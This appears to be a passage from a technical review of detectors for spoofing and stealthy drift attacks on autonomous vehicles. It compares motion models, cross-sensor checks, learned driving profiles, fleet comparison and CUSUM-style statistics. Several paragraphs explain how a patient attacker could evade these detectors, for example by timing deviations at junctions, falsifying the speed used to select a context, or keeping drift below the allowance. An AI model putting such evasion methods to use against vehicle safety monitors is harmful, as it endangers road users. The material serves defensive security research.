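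One model car followed another around a track at a distance of about 60 cm. The follower's camera and LiDAR each measured the distance to the leader and its sideways offset. The camera estimated distance from the apparent size of a printed tag, and the LiDAR detected a plate on the leader's back. The detector tracked the differences between the camera and LiDAR measurements, with a separate CUSUM for distance and for offset. It is one of the few tested references for following distance, which neither LD³ nor a lane camera can check.

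When a false camera image drifted slowly to one side, SAVIOR's running total never passed 20 per cent of its alarm level, while Shared Reality's kept growing until it raised an alarm. In another test, which varied how far the image moved per frame, Shared Reality took about six seconds to detect a shift of 5 pixels per frame and 0.17 seconds to detect one of 100. SAVIOR missed every shift below 70 pixels per frame but detected larger ones in less than a tenth of a second. The researchers therefore recommend running both.

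They also tried constant position errors of 5 to 60 mm, each with 11 thresholds. Shared Reality detected the 5 mm error at all 11 thresholds, while SAVIOR detected it at only five and needed an error of 55 mm to succeed at all of them. That sensitivity is unlikely to carry over to a full-size car, because LD³'s two measurements differed by up to 0.6 m in normal driving, more than a hundred times the 5 mm error.

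SAVIOR reliably caught a 55 mm error on the model car, but it missed errors of several metres in the AVMON tests and performed close to chance on the KAIST recordings. A detection result for a physical baseline therefore applies only to the vehicle, road and settings tested, so designers can't scale up a figure from a model car.

### Cost, coverage and lane markings

| Detector | What it needs | Where it is weak | Reported computing load |
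|---|---|---|---|
| SAVIOR | Steering and acceleration commands, fitted model | Bends and slow drift | 2.3% of a model car's processor |
| AVMON | The same, plus varied training data | Conditions missing from the training data | 4.1% of each control step on a small car |
| LD³ | Camera, lane map, visible lane lines | Junctions and unmarked roads | Adds a lane-detection network |
| Shared Reality | Camera and LiDAR that see the same vehicle | No vehicle ahead | 5.0% of a model car's processor |

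Processor load is unlikely to be the deciding factor. The percentages come from small, cheap computers, and a full-size autonomous car has far more processing power. LD³ needs no new hardware, because such cars already have cameras and detailed maps. Image processing usually takes up most of the processor time in a camera check, and in the Shared Reality cars it took several times as much as the check itself.

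Coverage is a more important limitation, because LD³ switches itself off where the map shows no lane lines, as at most junctions. Shen and colleagues examined 1,813 starting points for FusionRipper attacks and found that 15 of the attacks, or 0.8 per cent, reached their goal in such a place. They conclude that lane detection could protect against the other 99.2 per cent. That protection depends on the attacker being unable to choose where the deviation occurs, and someone who had already broken into the localization software could wait for a junction.

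A physical baseline could cover the gap. At 10 m/s, a car crosses a 20 m junction in two seconds. SAVIOR's model is too inaccurate for this, with an error of more than a metre after one second. A model with AVMON's average error of 0.16 m might be good enough if it performed as well on real roads. Shen and colleagues also regard the two approaches as complementary, provided the motion models improve.

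LiDAR localization can also serve as the reference, since it uses buildings and roadside objects and works without lane paint, but attackers can mislead it too. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports real-world experiments in which false laser signals caused position errors of at least 4.2 m, more than a typical lane width, in three widely used LiDAR algorithms. LiDAR is still a useful check on GPS if the attacker can only interfere with satellite signals, but designers shouldn't assume it is always correct.

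### Newer checks on satellite positions

Recent work has mostly continued to compare positions from satellite navigation systems (GNSS), such as GPS, with readings from the car's own sensors. Some defences work on the radio signal itself, but *Development of Vision-Language Model-based GNSS Spoofing Detection for Autonomous Vehicle Navigation* (2026) notes that they need special antennas and synchronised measurements, which many autonomous vehicles lack. Software that uses the existing sensors is easier to install.

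*GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (2025) compares the distance a car has moved according to GPS with the distance according to in-vehicle sensors. Its detector uses DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that groups similar data points and picks out isolated ones. The detector starts with a threshold based on 120,000 clean samples and keeps adjusting it, using only samples it has classified as normal. On real driving data with simulated attacks, its accuracy was 98.38 per cent for several small offsets and between 98.6 and almost 100 per cent for larger deceptions, such as false turns and stops.

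Accuracy combines missed attacks and false alarms in a single number, so it doesn't show how often a driver would face a false alarm. Adjusting the threshold may also make the detector vulnerable to drift. If the first small errors pass as normal, they become part of the data that sets the next threshold, and a patient attacker might be able to raise it gradually.

Two 2026 papers focus on gradual attacks. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Modeling for Continuous and Subtle GNSS Spoofing Detection* argues that existing detectors rely too heavily on fixed thresholds and on checks designed for particular manoeuvres. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* proposes looking separately at the residual's size, how fast it is changing and whether that change is speeding up. This could help detect attacks like FusionRipper, whose deviation can grow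 exponentially.

A residual's rate of change is harder to measure than the residual itself. If readings vary by 3 cm either way and arrive 20 times a second, noise alone can make two consecutive readings differ by 6 cm, which looks like a drift of 1.2 m/s. The detector has to smooth the data before it can pick out a real drift of 0.05 m/s, and smoothing uses some of the few seconds available to respond.

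## Baselines learned from driving decisions

A physical baseline predicts where a car will go at a given steering angle, but not whether it should steer that way. A car's motion can fit the physical model even when the car follows too closely or brakes too late. A driving profile learned from recorded decisions provides a baseline for these choices. Tsai and colleagues combine the two, using a mathematical model to describe the vehicle's state at each moment and learned components to account for the ordinary variation around it.

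In simulations, learned profiles have caught many sudden attacks, but researchers have hardly tested them against slow drift. Some of the published detectors would also raise hundreds of false alarms an hour in normal driving.

### Building a profile

A designer starts with driving decisions that would change before the harm occurs. These are the gap to the vehicle ahead and the timing of braking for a rear-end collision, the distance from the lane centre for a lane departure, and the choice of turns for a diverted car.

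Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, built a profile from 100 hours of test drives on public roads in Europe to find rare and dangerous situations, not attacks. They cut the recordings into six-second windows, starting a new one every three seconds, and described each window by its change in speed, lane keeping, collision risk, road type and weather. They measured the change in speed as a share of the higher speed because a 20 km/h drop is ordinary when braking from 200 to 180 km/h (a share of 0.10) but not from 30 to 10 km/h (0.67).

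A version of the isolation forest algorithm scored the windows. The algorithm repeatedly splits the data at random, and unusual windows end up alone after fewer splits than ordinary ones.

These features suit sudden events better than drift. A car that drifts sideways at 0.05 m/s moves only 0.3 m in six seconds, and the lane-keeping feature has three levels, based on how many lane boundaries are unsafe. Le and colleagues also sampled their windows at random so that the model would not depend on their order. Random sampling is reasonable for rare events, but it removes the trend that a drift detector needs. A profile for drift should store the lane offset in centimetres and keep the windows in sequence, with a summary for each trip.

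The recorded driving also has to be free of attacks. If a false position already pushes the car 20 cm to the left while the designer collects data, that offset becomes part of the normal baseline. Checking the recordings against an independent reference, such as a lane camera, reduces this risk.

The designer then divides the recordings by operating context, which leaves little data for each. A hundred hours give about 120,000 of these windows. Five speed bands, four road types, three kinds of weather and three levels of traffic make 180 contexts, so each has an average of about 670 windows, or just over half an hour of driving. The recordings are spread unevenly across contexts, and a busy motorway in snow may have no data at all. In such a context, it is safer for the detector to report that it has no baseline than to use one from dry weather.

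For each context, the profile stores the usual value of each feature and the range around it. A neural network that receives the context as an input can estimate both without storing them separately for each context. The threshold determines how far outside the range a value must be to raise an alarm.

Finally, the designer should test the profile on whole routes left out of training. Neighbouring windows in this example share three seconds of driving, so a random split would put parts of the same braking manoeuvre into both the training and the test data. Even windows that do not overlap share the same road, light and traffic if they come from the same route. For drift over weeks, holding out later dates also makes sense.

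### The same gap in slow traffic and on a motorway

Suppose a car follows the vehicle ahead at 15 m. Ben Othmane, Konapalli and Mareedu (2026), in *Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, give a formula for the safe gap that adaptive cruise control (ACC) should keep:

d = h × v + v² / (2a)

Here v is the car's speed, h is a time allowance of about 1.5 to 2.5 seconds, and a is a comfortable deceleration of about 3.4 m/s². The table uses h = 1.5 seconds and invented values for the recorded gaps.

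| | Slow traffic | Motorway |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 5 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Gap to the vehicle ahead | 15 m | 15 m |
| Time to cover the gap | 3.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Safe gap from the formula | 11 m | 177 m |
| Usual gap in the recordings | 14 m | 45 m |
| Normal range in the recordings | 9–22 m | 36–65 m |
| Residual | +1 m | −30 m |

A 15 m gap is ordinary in slow traffic but 30 m too short on the motorway. A profile that ignored context would have a single range of 9 to 65 m, so it would accept 15 m everywhere. It would also take much longer to detect slow drift. If the motorway gap shrank by a metre a week from 45 m, it would fall below the motorway range after about nine weeks but below the combined range only after about 36.

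The safe-gap formula would be a poor baseline on the motorway. It requires enough room to brake to a standstill, and every gap in these recordings is shorter than that, so the detector would alarm constantly. A profile describes how this car actually drives rather than how a car should drive.

An attacker who can falsify the context can hide a drift. Cruise control of this kind calculates the safe gap from its own speed estimate. If that estimate is 25 m/s when the car is travelling at 30 m/s, the formula gives 129 m instead of 177 m, so the car follows more closely. A profile that uses the same false speed to look up the normal range will also give a shorter gap, so the change looks normal. The speed used to select the context therefore has to come from an independent reference.

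### Predicting or reconstructing trajectories

One way to learn a baseline is to train a model on normal trajectories and measure how badly a new trajectory fits. The model can either predict the next few seconds of the trajectory or reproduce the trajectory it was given.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, detected attacks by reconstructing trajectories with a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network generates artificial trajectories of speed, gap and acceleration, and the other learns to distinguish them from the training data. After training, the generator produces trajectories that look normal. To check a new trajectory, the detector searches for the closest one the generator can produce. The difference between the two is the residual, and the detector raises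 an alarm when it exceeds a threshold set from separate attack-free data.

The training and test data came from a simulated ring road with human-driven and ACC cars. One simulated attack added random disturbances to the acceleration commands, another falsified the measured gap and relative speed, and a third delayed those measurements by a second. With two seconds of data, the detector caught essentially every attack. Its overall accuracy was 86 per cent, and 78 per cent of its alarms were correct. Two older neural-network methods had accuracies of 61 to 75 per cent.

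The remaining errors were almost all false alarms. The reported figures imply that the detector flagged about 28 per cent of the normal two-second samples. A car that checked a new sample every two seconds would have about 500 false alarms an hour. With six-second samples, which gave the best accuracy (91 per cent), the rate falls to about 18 per cent of samples, or 110 alarms an hour. The paper gives no detection delay, but the detector must fill a sample before it can respond to an attack.

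*Cybersecurity-Focused Anomaly Detection in Connected Autonomous Vehicles Using Machine Learning* (Lebaku, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses prediction to detect anomalies. The study simulated 50 minutes of driving by ten cars that share their positions on a 30 km single-lane road. A random forest (a large set of decision trees) and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences) used 15 seconds of positions to predict the next five seconds. The detector adds up the prediction errors of all ten cars.

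Lebaku and colleagues simulated an attack in which the gap that one car perceives gradually shrinks. In other runs, the perceived gap was ten times too large or fluctuated at random. They show how the cars respond to each attack but report no detection rate, detection delay or measured false-alarm rate. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of normal errors, so about 5 per cent of normal samples should exceed it. At one sample a second, that is about 180 false alarms an hour.

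The study's main evidence is that the models predict positions well, with an R² (the share of variation a model explains) of 0.983 for the random forest and 0.9998 for the LSTM. But positions on this road range over 30 km, so a model can explain nearly all the variation and still be far off. The average errors were 5.7 and 82, apparently in metres. Even the smaller error is greater than the 5 m length of a simulated car.

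A gap that shrinks at 0.05 m/s changes by only 0.25 m over a five-second prediction. The model also receives the previous 15 seconds, so once the drift is in that input, a good model will predict that it continues. Adding up the errors of ten cars hides the drift further, because one car's drift has to stand out against the ordinary errors of the other nine. A reconstruction model can also miss the drift, because it can reproduce each short piece of the trajectory accurately until the gap itself becomes unusual.

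Ben Othmane and colleagues expect learned detectors to catch gradual false signals that a Kalman filter would miss, but their proof that such a detector keeps the car safe assumes the detector is accurate and fast enough. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) reports an attack that kept a car outside its lane for more than nine seconds. Two learned monitors raised alarms on 2.1 and 1.6 per cent of samples during the attack, compared with 1 per cent in normal driving. A difference that small can be detected only by counting alarms over many samples.

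### Inferring what the car is trying to do

A detector can learn to score how good driving is, rather than learn typical positions, and then look for driving that scores badly. Inverse reinforcement learning infers this score, called a reward, from examples of driving. Bastola, Pesé and colleagues (2025) used it in a detector called TRAP, described in *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

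Their method has three steps:

1. They add different amounts of noise to a competent simulated driver and rank the resulting drives from worst to best.
2. They train a network to give each moment a reward, so that better drives have higher totals. For two drives with totals J₁ and J₂, the model's probability that the second is better is exp(J₂) / (exp(J₁) + exp(J₂)). With totals of 1 and 3, that is 0.88.
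3. They label the drives that end in a crash or off the road, cut off the ends, and train a small language model, DistilBERT, to recognise from the earlier part that a drive will end badly.

The random cuts force the model to use early warning signs. Its inputs are laser distance measurements, signals from lane and roadside detectors, the car's actions and the inferred rewards. TRAP therefore evaluates the car that carries the sensors, not the road users around it.

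Bastola and colleagues trained TRAP on 5,000 simulated drives and tested it on more than 14,000. The anomalies were risky driving, such as tailgating, zigzagging and sudden braking, and none were attacks. TRAP found 90.2 per cent of the anomalous drives, with a precision of 0.754. An ordinary isolation forest had higher precision but missed many more anomalies.

The reported precision, recall and accuracy imply that about 44 per cent of the test drives were anomalous and that TRAP flagged about 23 per cent of the normal ones. Anomalies are much rarer on real roads. If one drive in a thousand were anomalous and TRAP's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, it would raise about 250 false alarms for every correct one. The paper gives priority to missing few anomalies, but that many false alarms would make the alarm useless without a second check. The paper doesn't report a detection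 delay in seconds.

The paper mentions gradual drift on a straight road as a possible result of misalignment or a cyberattack, and notes that it might be less apparent in training data than braking or sharp turns. The paper does not test such drift, and the rules that label its test drives would mostly classify slow drift as normal. For example, a sudden turn requires a lateral acceleration above 0.8 m/s², but a car drifting sideways at a steady 0.05 m/s has almost no lateral acceleration.

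An inferred objective could still help detect drift, because a car that moves steadily towards the lane line, or accepts ever shorter gaps, should receive lower rewards even if each movement is smooth. However, if the training drives already contain the same drift, the model may learn to reward it. The model may also miss an attack that does not make the driving worse. In the diversion experiments by Sun and colleagues, the diverted cars' path curvature, hard braking and steering reversals were comparable to those of cars driving the same route normally.

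### Car-following rules calibrated on clean data

In October 2026, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, proposed a baseline that is easier to interpret. It describes how strongly a car should react to the gap, its own speed and the relative speed of the vehicle ahead. Their starting point is the intelligent driver model, a standard equation for car following:

acceleration = A × [1 − (v/v₀)ⁿ − (s*/s)²]

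Here s is the actual gap, s* is the target gap, v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed on an empty road, A is its maximum acceleration and n is a fixed exponent. When both vehicles travel at the same speed, s* is a minimum distance plus a fixed time multiplied by v.

Yang and colleagues use this equation to calculate how sensitive the car's acceleration is to the gap, to how fast the vehicle ahead is pulling away, and to the car's own speed. Acceleration should increase with the first two and decrease with the third. They record the smallest and largest value of each sensitivity in attack-free simulation. The detector triggers if any sensitivity later falls outside its recorded range.

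The sensitivity of acceleration to the gap s is 2A(s*)²/s³, where s* is the desired gap. With the parameters that Yang and colleagues calibrated on recordings of production ACC cars, a car at 25 m/s has a desired gap of 10 + 0.96 × 25 = 34 m. At that gap, an extra metre adds 0.069 m/s² of acceleration. If the gap shrinks to 30 m at the same speed, the sensitivity rises to 0.101 m/s² per metre. A slow drift in the gap would therefore move the sensitivity steadily towards the edge of its interval, provided the measured gap is correct.

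An attack on the gap measurement could hide the drift completely. If the sensor overstates the gap by 4 m, the controller closes the real gap to 30 m while the reported gap stays at 34 m. TRACER calculates the sensitivity from the reported values, so it stays at 0.069. As in the lane example, the detector needs an independent reference for the gap.

Yang and colleagues tested TRACER on a simulated 300-metre ring road with six vehicles. They tried six attacks, including disturbed acceleration commands, false gap measurements and data from the wrong vehicle ahead, and ran each ten times. TRACER triggered in all 60 runs.

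TRACER triggered in less than 0.1 seconds for five of the attacks. The exception froze the speed reading at its value when the attack began. In steady traffic the frozen value is nearly correct at first, so the error in the gap builds up slowly, and TRACER needed 8.68 seconds on average to detect the attack (standard deviation 4.02 seconds). This is the only measured delay for a gradual effect among the learned detectors described here. It suggests that detection times for sudden attacks are a poor guide to how long a slow one would go undetected, and even this attack developed within seconds rather than weeks.

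The paper gives no false-trigger rate. The intervals include every value from the steady part of the attack-free simulation, so those values cannot cause a trigger. But the simulated road has one lane and no junctions, and no cars cut in. On a real motorway, a car pulling into the gap could push a sensitivity outside its interval without any attack. Yang and colleagues say they have not yet validated the system in real conditions.

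TRACER also tries to restore normal driving after it triggers. One network estimates the true state from the last eight observations, and another chooses the car's next speed. Compared with an attack-free run, the gap was off by an average of 0.21 to 0.41 m and the speed by 0.07 to 0.12 m/s, depending on the attack. TRACER's gap error was lower than that of six other recovery methods under every attack, although under two attacks the next-best method was only a few millimetres worse.

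Under the frozen-speed attack, one competing model had half TRACER's speed error, but its gap was off by about 10 m. A recovery can therefore match the normal speed and still be unsafe. Calculating the recovered gap also requires the real speed of the vehicle ahead. The simulation assumes that a car under attack would have a trustworthy source for that speed.

### Checking the camera images instead

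An end-to-end system has no separate estimate of the gap or lane position to compare with a profile. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) tested such systems under camera interference and introduced a detector for that interference. The detector checks whether the left, centre and right cameras agree and whether each image fits the previous one.

The researchers trained the detector on normal images and on three simulated attacks, which blurred the images, added coloured stripes or inserted ghost objects. It correctly classified all 4,450 samples from a separate test route, including 1,780 normal ones, and took 0.16 milliseconds per sample. The false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.17 per cent per sample, at 95 per cent confidence. With the camera recording 20 images a second, that would mean about 120 false alarms an hour, so a longer test on normal driving would be worthwhile.

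AD² is a classifier for known attacks, not a baseline of normal driving. A comparison method that looked only for departures from normal images could partly distinguish blurred images from normal ones, but not images with stripes or ghost objects. AD²'s perfect score on these three attacks is therefore little evidence that it would detect a fourth kind, and it was not tested against attackers who know how it works. It would probably also miss slow drift, because a car drifting at 0.05 m/s moves only 2.5 mm between two images, and the camera images are genuine when the false data enter through GPS or the steering commands.

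The table shows how far each test applies to gradual attacks on a single vehicle.

| Detector | Attacks | Gradual change | What it judges | Length of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Three, simulated | Not tested | ACC cars in traffic | Samples of 2–12 s |
| Lebaku and colleagues | False gaps, simulated | Simulated, but no detection result | Ten connected cars together | 50 minutes |
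| TRAP | None | Not tested | The car with the sensors | Separate simulated drives |
| TRACER | Six, simulated | One effect that built up over seconds | The car's own following behaviour | 8 minutes |
| AD² | Three, simulated | Not tested | The car's own camera images | 1.13 km route |

Li and colleagues' detector is best suited to assessing other road users, because a roadside sensor could in principle measure a passing car's speed and gap. Lebaku and colleagues' detector also covers other vehicles, but its combined error does not show which car is drifting. None of the five studies followed one vehicle across many trips.

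### Comparing a vehicle with its peers

*Wisdom of Crowds*, by Rögnvaldsson, Byttner and colleagues, describes a 30-month field test on city buses. Each bus built simple models of its own signals and sent them over a wireless link, and a separate program looked for buses that deviated from the rest of the fleet. Nowaczyk, Rögnvaldsson and Byttner developed this into a system that keeps learning throughout a vehicle's life despite limited computing power and communication.

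The comparison can be simple. In *Evaluation of Self-Organized Approach for Predicting Compressor Faults*, each bus builds a histogram of how often each value of one air-pressure signal occurs, and the method compares these histograms across the fleet. These studies show that comparing vehicles over months is practical, but not that it would expose an attacker, because they looked for mechanical faults and air pressure is not a driving decision.

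Each autonomous car could send a histogram of its following gaps or lane offsets after every trip. These histograms can be compared fairly only between cars that run the same software on the same roads in similar conditions. *A general anomaly detection framework for fleet-based condition monitoring of machines* (2019) proposes grouping machines by their characteristics and operating conditions before looking for the ones that deviate. To reduce false alarms, it suggests waiting until a machine has deviated in several consecutive windows. That delay would be acceptable for detecting drift over weeks, but too long if a car is about to leave its lane.

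*Advanced Analytics for Connected Cars Cyber Security* (2017) describes a similar division of work. Detection inside the car is fast, but finding anomalies across a fleet is much harder from inside a car, so the design sends selected data to a central server. A car could likewise use an on-board detector for attacks that take seconds and leave the slow comparison to the server.

The main advantage of peer comparison is that it cancels out changes that affect all vehicles. The table gives an invented example using the average time gap to the vehicle ahead on one stretch of motorway. The last column compares the car's gap with a fixed baseline of 1.6 seconds, recorded before the attack.

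| Situation | Car A | Its peers | Difference from peers | Difference from fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 1.6 s | 1.6 s | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy rain | 1.9 s | 1.9 s | 0 | +0.3 s |
| Attack on car A | 1.3 s | 1.6 s | −0.3 s | −0.3 s |
| Attack on every car | 1.3 s | 1.3 s | 0 | −0.3 s |

The fixed baseline would need a separate range for rain, but the comparison with other cars needs no adjustment. That comparison also reveals a slow drift in car A's driving in any season.

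An attack on every car, such as one through a shared software update or a false map, removes this advantage. All the cars shift together, so the difference between them stays at zero however fast the attack proceeds. An attack on most of the fleet can be even more confusing, because the unaffected cars then look abnormal. The 2019 framework has the same limitation because it assumes that most machines are healthy and treats small groups as suspicious.

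A fixed baseline would catch the fleet-wide shift in the example, so the server should keep one alongside the comparison with peers. It must not update that baseline automatically with new driving, or the altered behaviour will gradually count as normal. However, a legitimate software update can also change how every car follows the vehicle ahead. One solution is to release each update to a small part of the fleet first, so that the cars with the old version provide a comparison for a few weeks. This does not help against an attack that starts only after the whole fleet has the update.

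## Adding up small deviations over time

Every baseline, whether a motion model, a second sensor or a driving profile, produces a series of residuals, and the detector has to flag when that series is abnormal. If a sensor's readings normally vary by about 10 cm, a false 10 cm offset looks ordinary in a single reading but stands out over a few seconds.

### Limits on single readings

The simplest test raises an alarm when one residual exceeds a fixed limit. Suppose residuals arrive ten times a second and vary around zero with a standard deviation of 10 cm. With a limit of 50 cm (five standard deviations), noise alone causes a false alarm about once every 48 hours of driving. If an attack adds a steady 10 cm to the residuals, the average wait for an alarm is about 53 minutes. A limit of 30 cm cuts the wait to about four seconds but causes nearly 100 false alarms an hour.

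The chi-squared test applies the same idea to several quantities at once. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, define its statistic as

z = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals, and the matrix Σ describes how much each residual normally varies and how they vary together. For a single quantity, z is r²/σ², where σ is the standard deviation, so an alarm at z > 25 is the same as the 50 cm limit.

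With two quantities, the test can detect combinations of errors that separate limits on each would miss. Suppose a car's lateral position and heading are each off by 1.5 standard deviations. If the two normally vary independently, z is 4.5. If they normally move together, with a correlation of 0.8, z is 2.5 when both errors have the same direction and 22.5 when they have opposite directions. Without an attack, z exceeds 9.21 in 1 per cent of samples, so at that threshold only the opposite errors raise an alarm.

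The chi-squared test still judges each moment separately, however, so it is as weak against small persistent errors as a simple limit.

### Averages over recent readings

A detector can average the residuals in a fixed window instead. The average of 40 independent readings has a standard deviation of 1.6 cm, so a limit of five standard deviations falls from 50 cm to 7.9 cm. When a steady 10 cm error begins, the average passes that limit once 32 of the 40 readings contain the error, so the alarm comes after 3.2 seconds instead of 53 minutes.

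A window of 400 readings lowers the limit to 2.5 cm, so the test can detect much smaller errors, but it now takes about ten seconds to detect the 10 cm error. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) covers a related test that adds up z, a squared measure of the error, over the window. Squaring removes the direction of each error, so this test also responds to errors that swing from side to side.

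An exponentially weighted average has no fixed window. It updates a running value x with each new residual:

x(k) = β r(k) + (1 − β) x(k−1)

The factor β, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest reading, and the weight of older readings shrinks gradually. The review *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) gives a version that divides each residual by its normal variation and then calculates the statistic (2 − β)/β × x². With β = 0.05, a steady error of one standard deviation pushes this statistic towards 39. It passes 25 after 32 readings, as quickly as the 40-reading window.

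*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) points out that with β = 1 the average has no memory and becomes the chi-squared test. It also notes that some persistent changes lower the statistic. An attacker could cause this by replacing a noisy signal with an unnaturally smooth one.

### The running total: CUSUM

CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up only the part of each residual that exceeds an allowance b:

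S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

The total S starts at zero. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds the threshold τ, then resets S to zero. The table shows three noise-free residuals at ten samples per second, with b = 0.10 m and τ = 1.0 m. The ramp at sample k is 0.05 m + 0.001 m × k, so it grows by one centimetre per second.

| Sample k | Total for a steady 0.15 m | Total for a steady 0.09 m | Ramp residual | Total for the ramp |
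|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 m | 0 | 0.060 m | 0 |
| 20 | 1.00 m | 0 | 0.070 m | 0 |
| 21 | 1.05 m (alarm) | 0 | 0.071 m | 0 |
| 50 | – | 0 | 0.100 m | 0 |
| 70 | – | 0 | 0.120 m | 0.21 m |
| 94 | – | 0 | 0.144 m | 0.99 m |
| 95 | – | 0 | 0.145 m | 1.035 m (alarm) |

The steady 0.15 m residual adds 0.05 m per sample and raises an alarm at sample 21, after 2.1 seconds. The 0.09 m residual never raises an alarm because it stays below the allowance. The ramp adds nothing for the first five seconds. Its total then grows increasingly fast and raises an alarm at sample 95, when the residual is 0.145 m.

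The zero in the formula keeps the total from going negative during normal driving. Without it, the 10 cm noise from earlier would give an average absolute residual of about 8 cm, so each sample would subtract about 2 cm from the total on average. After an hour the total would be around −700 m, and an attack would have to offset all of that before the detector raised an alarm.

The allowance has to be larger than the average normal input, or the total climbs even without an attack. Murguia and Ruths, who feed z into CUSUM instead of |r|, showed this in a simulated chemical reactor. The total kept growing when the allowance was 5 per cent below the required minimum and stayed bounded when it was 5 per cent above.

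Noise also changes the result for the 0.09 m error. The error and 10 cm noise together produce an average absolute residual of about 11 cm, above the allowance. The total then grows by about 1 cm per sample and reaches the threshold after roughly ten seconds.

### Using the direction of the error

An attack that pushes a car towards one side of its lane produces errors that mostly have the same sign. The absolute value in CUSUM discards that information. A signed version keeps two totals, one for each direction:

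S⁺(k) = max(0, S⁺(k−1) + r(k) − b)

S⁻(k) = max(0, S⁻(k−1) − r(k) − b)

The detector raises an alarm when either total exceeds τ. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* gives this rule using the smaller of the two totals, which looks like a slip because a steady drift to one side raises only one of them.

With 10 cm noise and a steady 5 cm error, averaging absolute residuals takes roughly nine times as many readings as averaging signed residuals to find the error with the same confidence. The error moves the average signed residual from 0 to 5 cm but the average absolute residual only from about 8 to 9 cm, and this difference outweighs the greater noise in the signed residuals. The signed version does worse when the car weaves. With b = 0.10 m, a noise-free residual that alternates between +15 and −15 cm never triggers the signed version, but it triggers the absolute version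 at sample 21.

Some tests rely mainly on the signs of the residuals. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the residuals in a window from smallest to largest absolute value, then adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. Without an attack, the two sums should be similar. In the eight-second series near the beginning of this reference, both sums are 18 for the random noise. For the slow ramp, the positive sum is 36 and the negative sum is 0, because all the residuals are positive.

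*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* tested this on a simulated ground vehicle with a false speed reading. The false data shifted the residuals slightly to one side and made them less variable. The researchers set each test to flag about 5 per cent of samples in normal driving and used a window of 100 samples, or five seconds. Under attack, the signed-rank test flagged 99.8 per cent of samples. CUSUM flagged 3.6 per cent and the single-reading limit 3.9 per cent, so neither detected the attack.

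In an experiment with a real ground vehicle, false heading data led it into a taped-off area without triggering the single-reading limit, but the signed-rank test's alarm rate rose. The vehicle's intended speed was only 0.15 m/s, so the result is weak evidence of how long detection would take in a car.

The same paper uses a second test that counts how often the residual switches between rising and falling. This test detected a repeating pattern that the signed-rank test missed. It is much less useful for drift, because a ramp of 1 mm per sample hardly changes the order of rises and falls when the noise is 10 cm.

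*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) presents CUSIGN, a detector that checks whether each z is above or below its normal median and keeps running counts of the results, without storing a window. When a count reaches its limit, CUSIGN raises an alarm and resets that count. With the limit used in the paper, alarms occur on one sample in six during normal driving, so a change in the alarm rate signals a possible attack. In a simulation, a small persistent error moved the rate outside its expected range of about 10 to 23 per cent, while CUSUM's alarm rate stayed normal.

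The simulated attacker could cancel the sensor's natural noise, which left a constant residual. CUSIGN may therefore have responded to the missing noise as much as to the error. A spoofer who adds a false offset to a signal that is still noisy would be harder to detect with CUSIGN. CUSIGN also doesn't account for how large an error is or whether it points left or right. Bonczek and Bezzo recommend combining it with CUSUM.

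### When the noise itself persists

All the calculations above assume that the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next, as Murguia and Ruths do when they tune CUSUM. Driving data often breaks this assumption. A motion model can be wrong in the same direction throughout a long bend, and a lane mapped 5 cm out of place stays out of place for the whole street.

If neighbouring residuals have a correlation of 0.9, the 40-reading average varies by about 6 cm instead of the 1.6 cm expected for independent residuals. Noise then exceeds the 7.9 cm limit in roughly one sample in five, rather than about once in 1.7 million samples.

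The other tests have similar problems. CUSUM adds up the errors in a bend as if they were an attack, and the signed-rank test finds too many residuals on one side of zero. For a single-reading limit or the chi-squared test, the overall alarm rate doesn't change, but the alarms come in clusters. Several alarms in a row may then seem to confirm each other even though they all come from the same bend.

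One remedy is to subtract the predictable part of each residual, here 0.9 times the previous residual. This makes the remaining noise independent and reduces it from 10 to 4.4 cm, but it also reduces a steady 10 cm error to 1 cm. No calculation can fully solve this, because correlated readings contain less new information. It is safer to measure how much the average or running total varies on attack-free drives than to calculate it from the noise in single readings.

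### An early test with gradual drift

van Wyk (2019), in *Real-Time Prediction and Decision Making in Connected and Automated Vehicles*, compared a single-moment test with one that uses a window. The study, published with three colleagues, used a 2,980-second trip by a real car, with ten readings per second of its speed, GPS speed and acceleration. Van Wyk then added simulated errors to the recording, including gradual drift and sudden changes that lasted for one reading.

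The detector has two stages. A neural network examines about a second of readings from all three sensors and excludes any sensor that looks wrong. The remaining readings go to Kalman filters with a chi-squared test. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of anomalies found with the share of alarms that are correct. A perfect score is 100%.

| Simulated error | Kalman filter | Neural network | Combined |
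|---|---|---|---|
| Drift to 4 m/s in 1 s | 93.4 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| Drift to 4 m/s in 2 s | 93.8 | 97.2 | 97.4 |
| Drift to 2 m/s in 1 s | 87.9 | 94.0 | 94.2 |
| Drift to 2 m/s in 2 s | 86.7 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Sudden, smallest | 48.5 | 66.0 | 67.4 |
| Sudden, 4 times larger | 85.3 | 91.5 | 91.7 |
| Sudden, 20 times larger | 97.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
| Sudden, 400 times larger | 99.8 | 99.5 | 99.5 |

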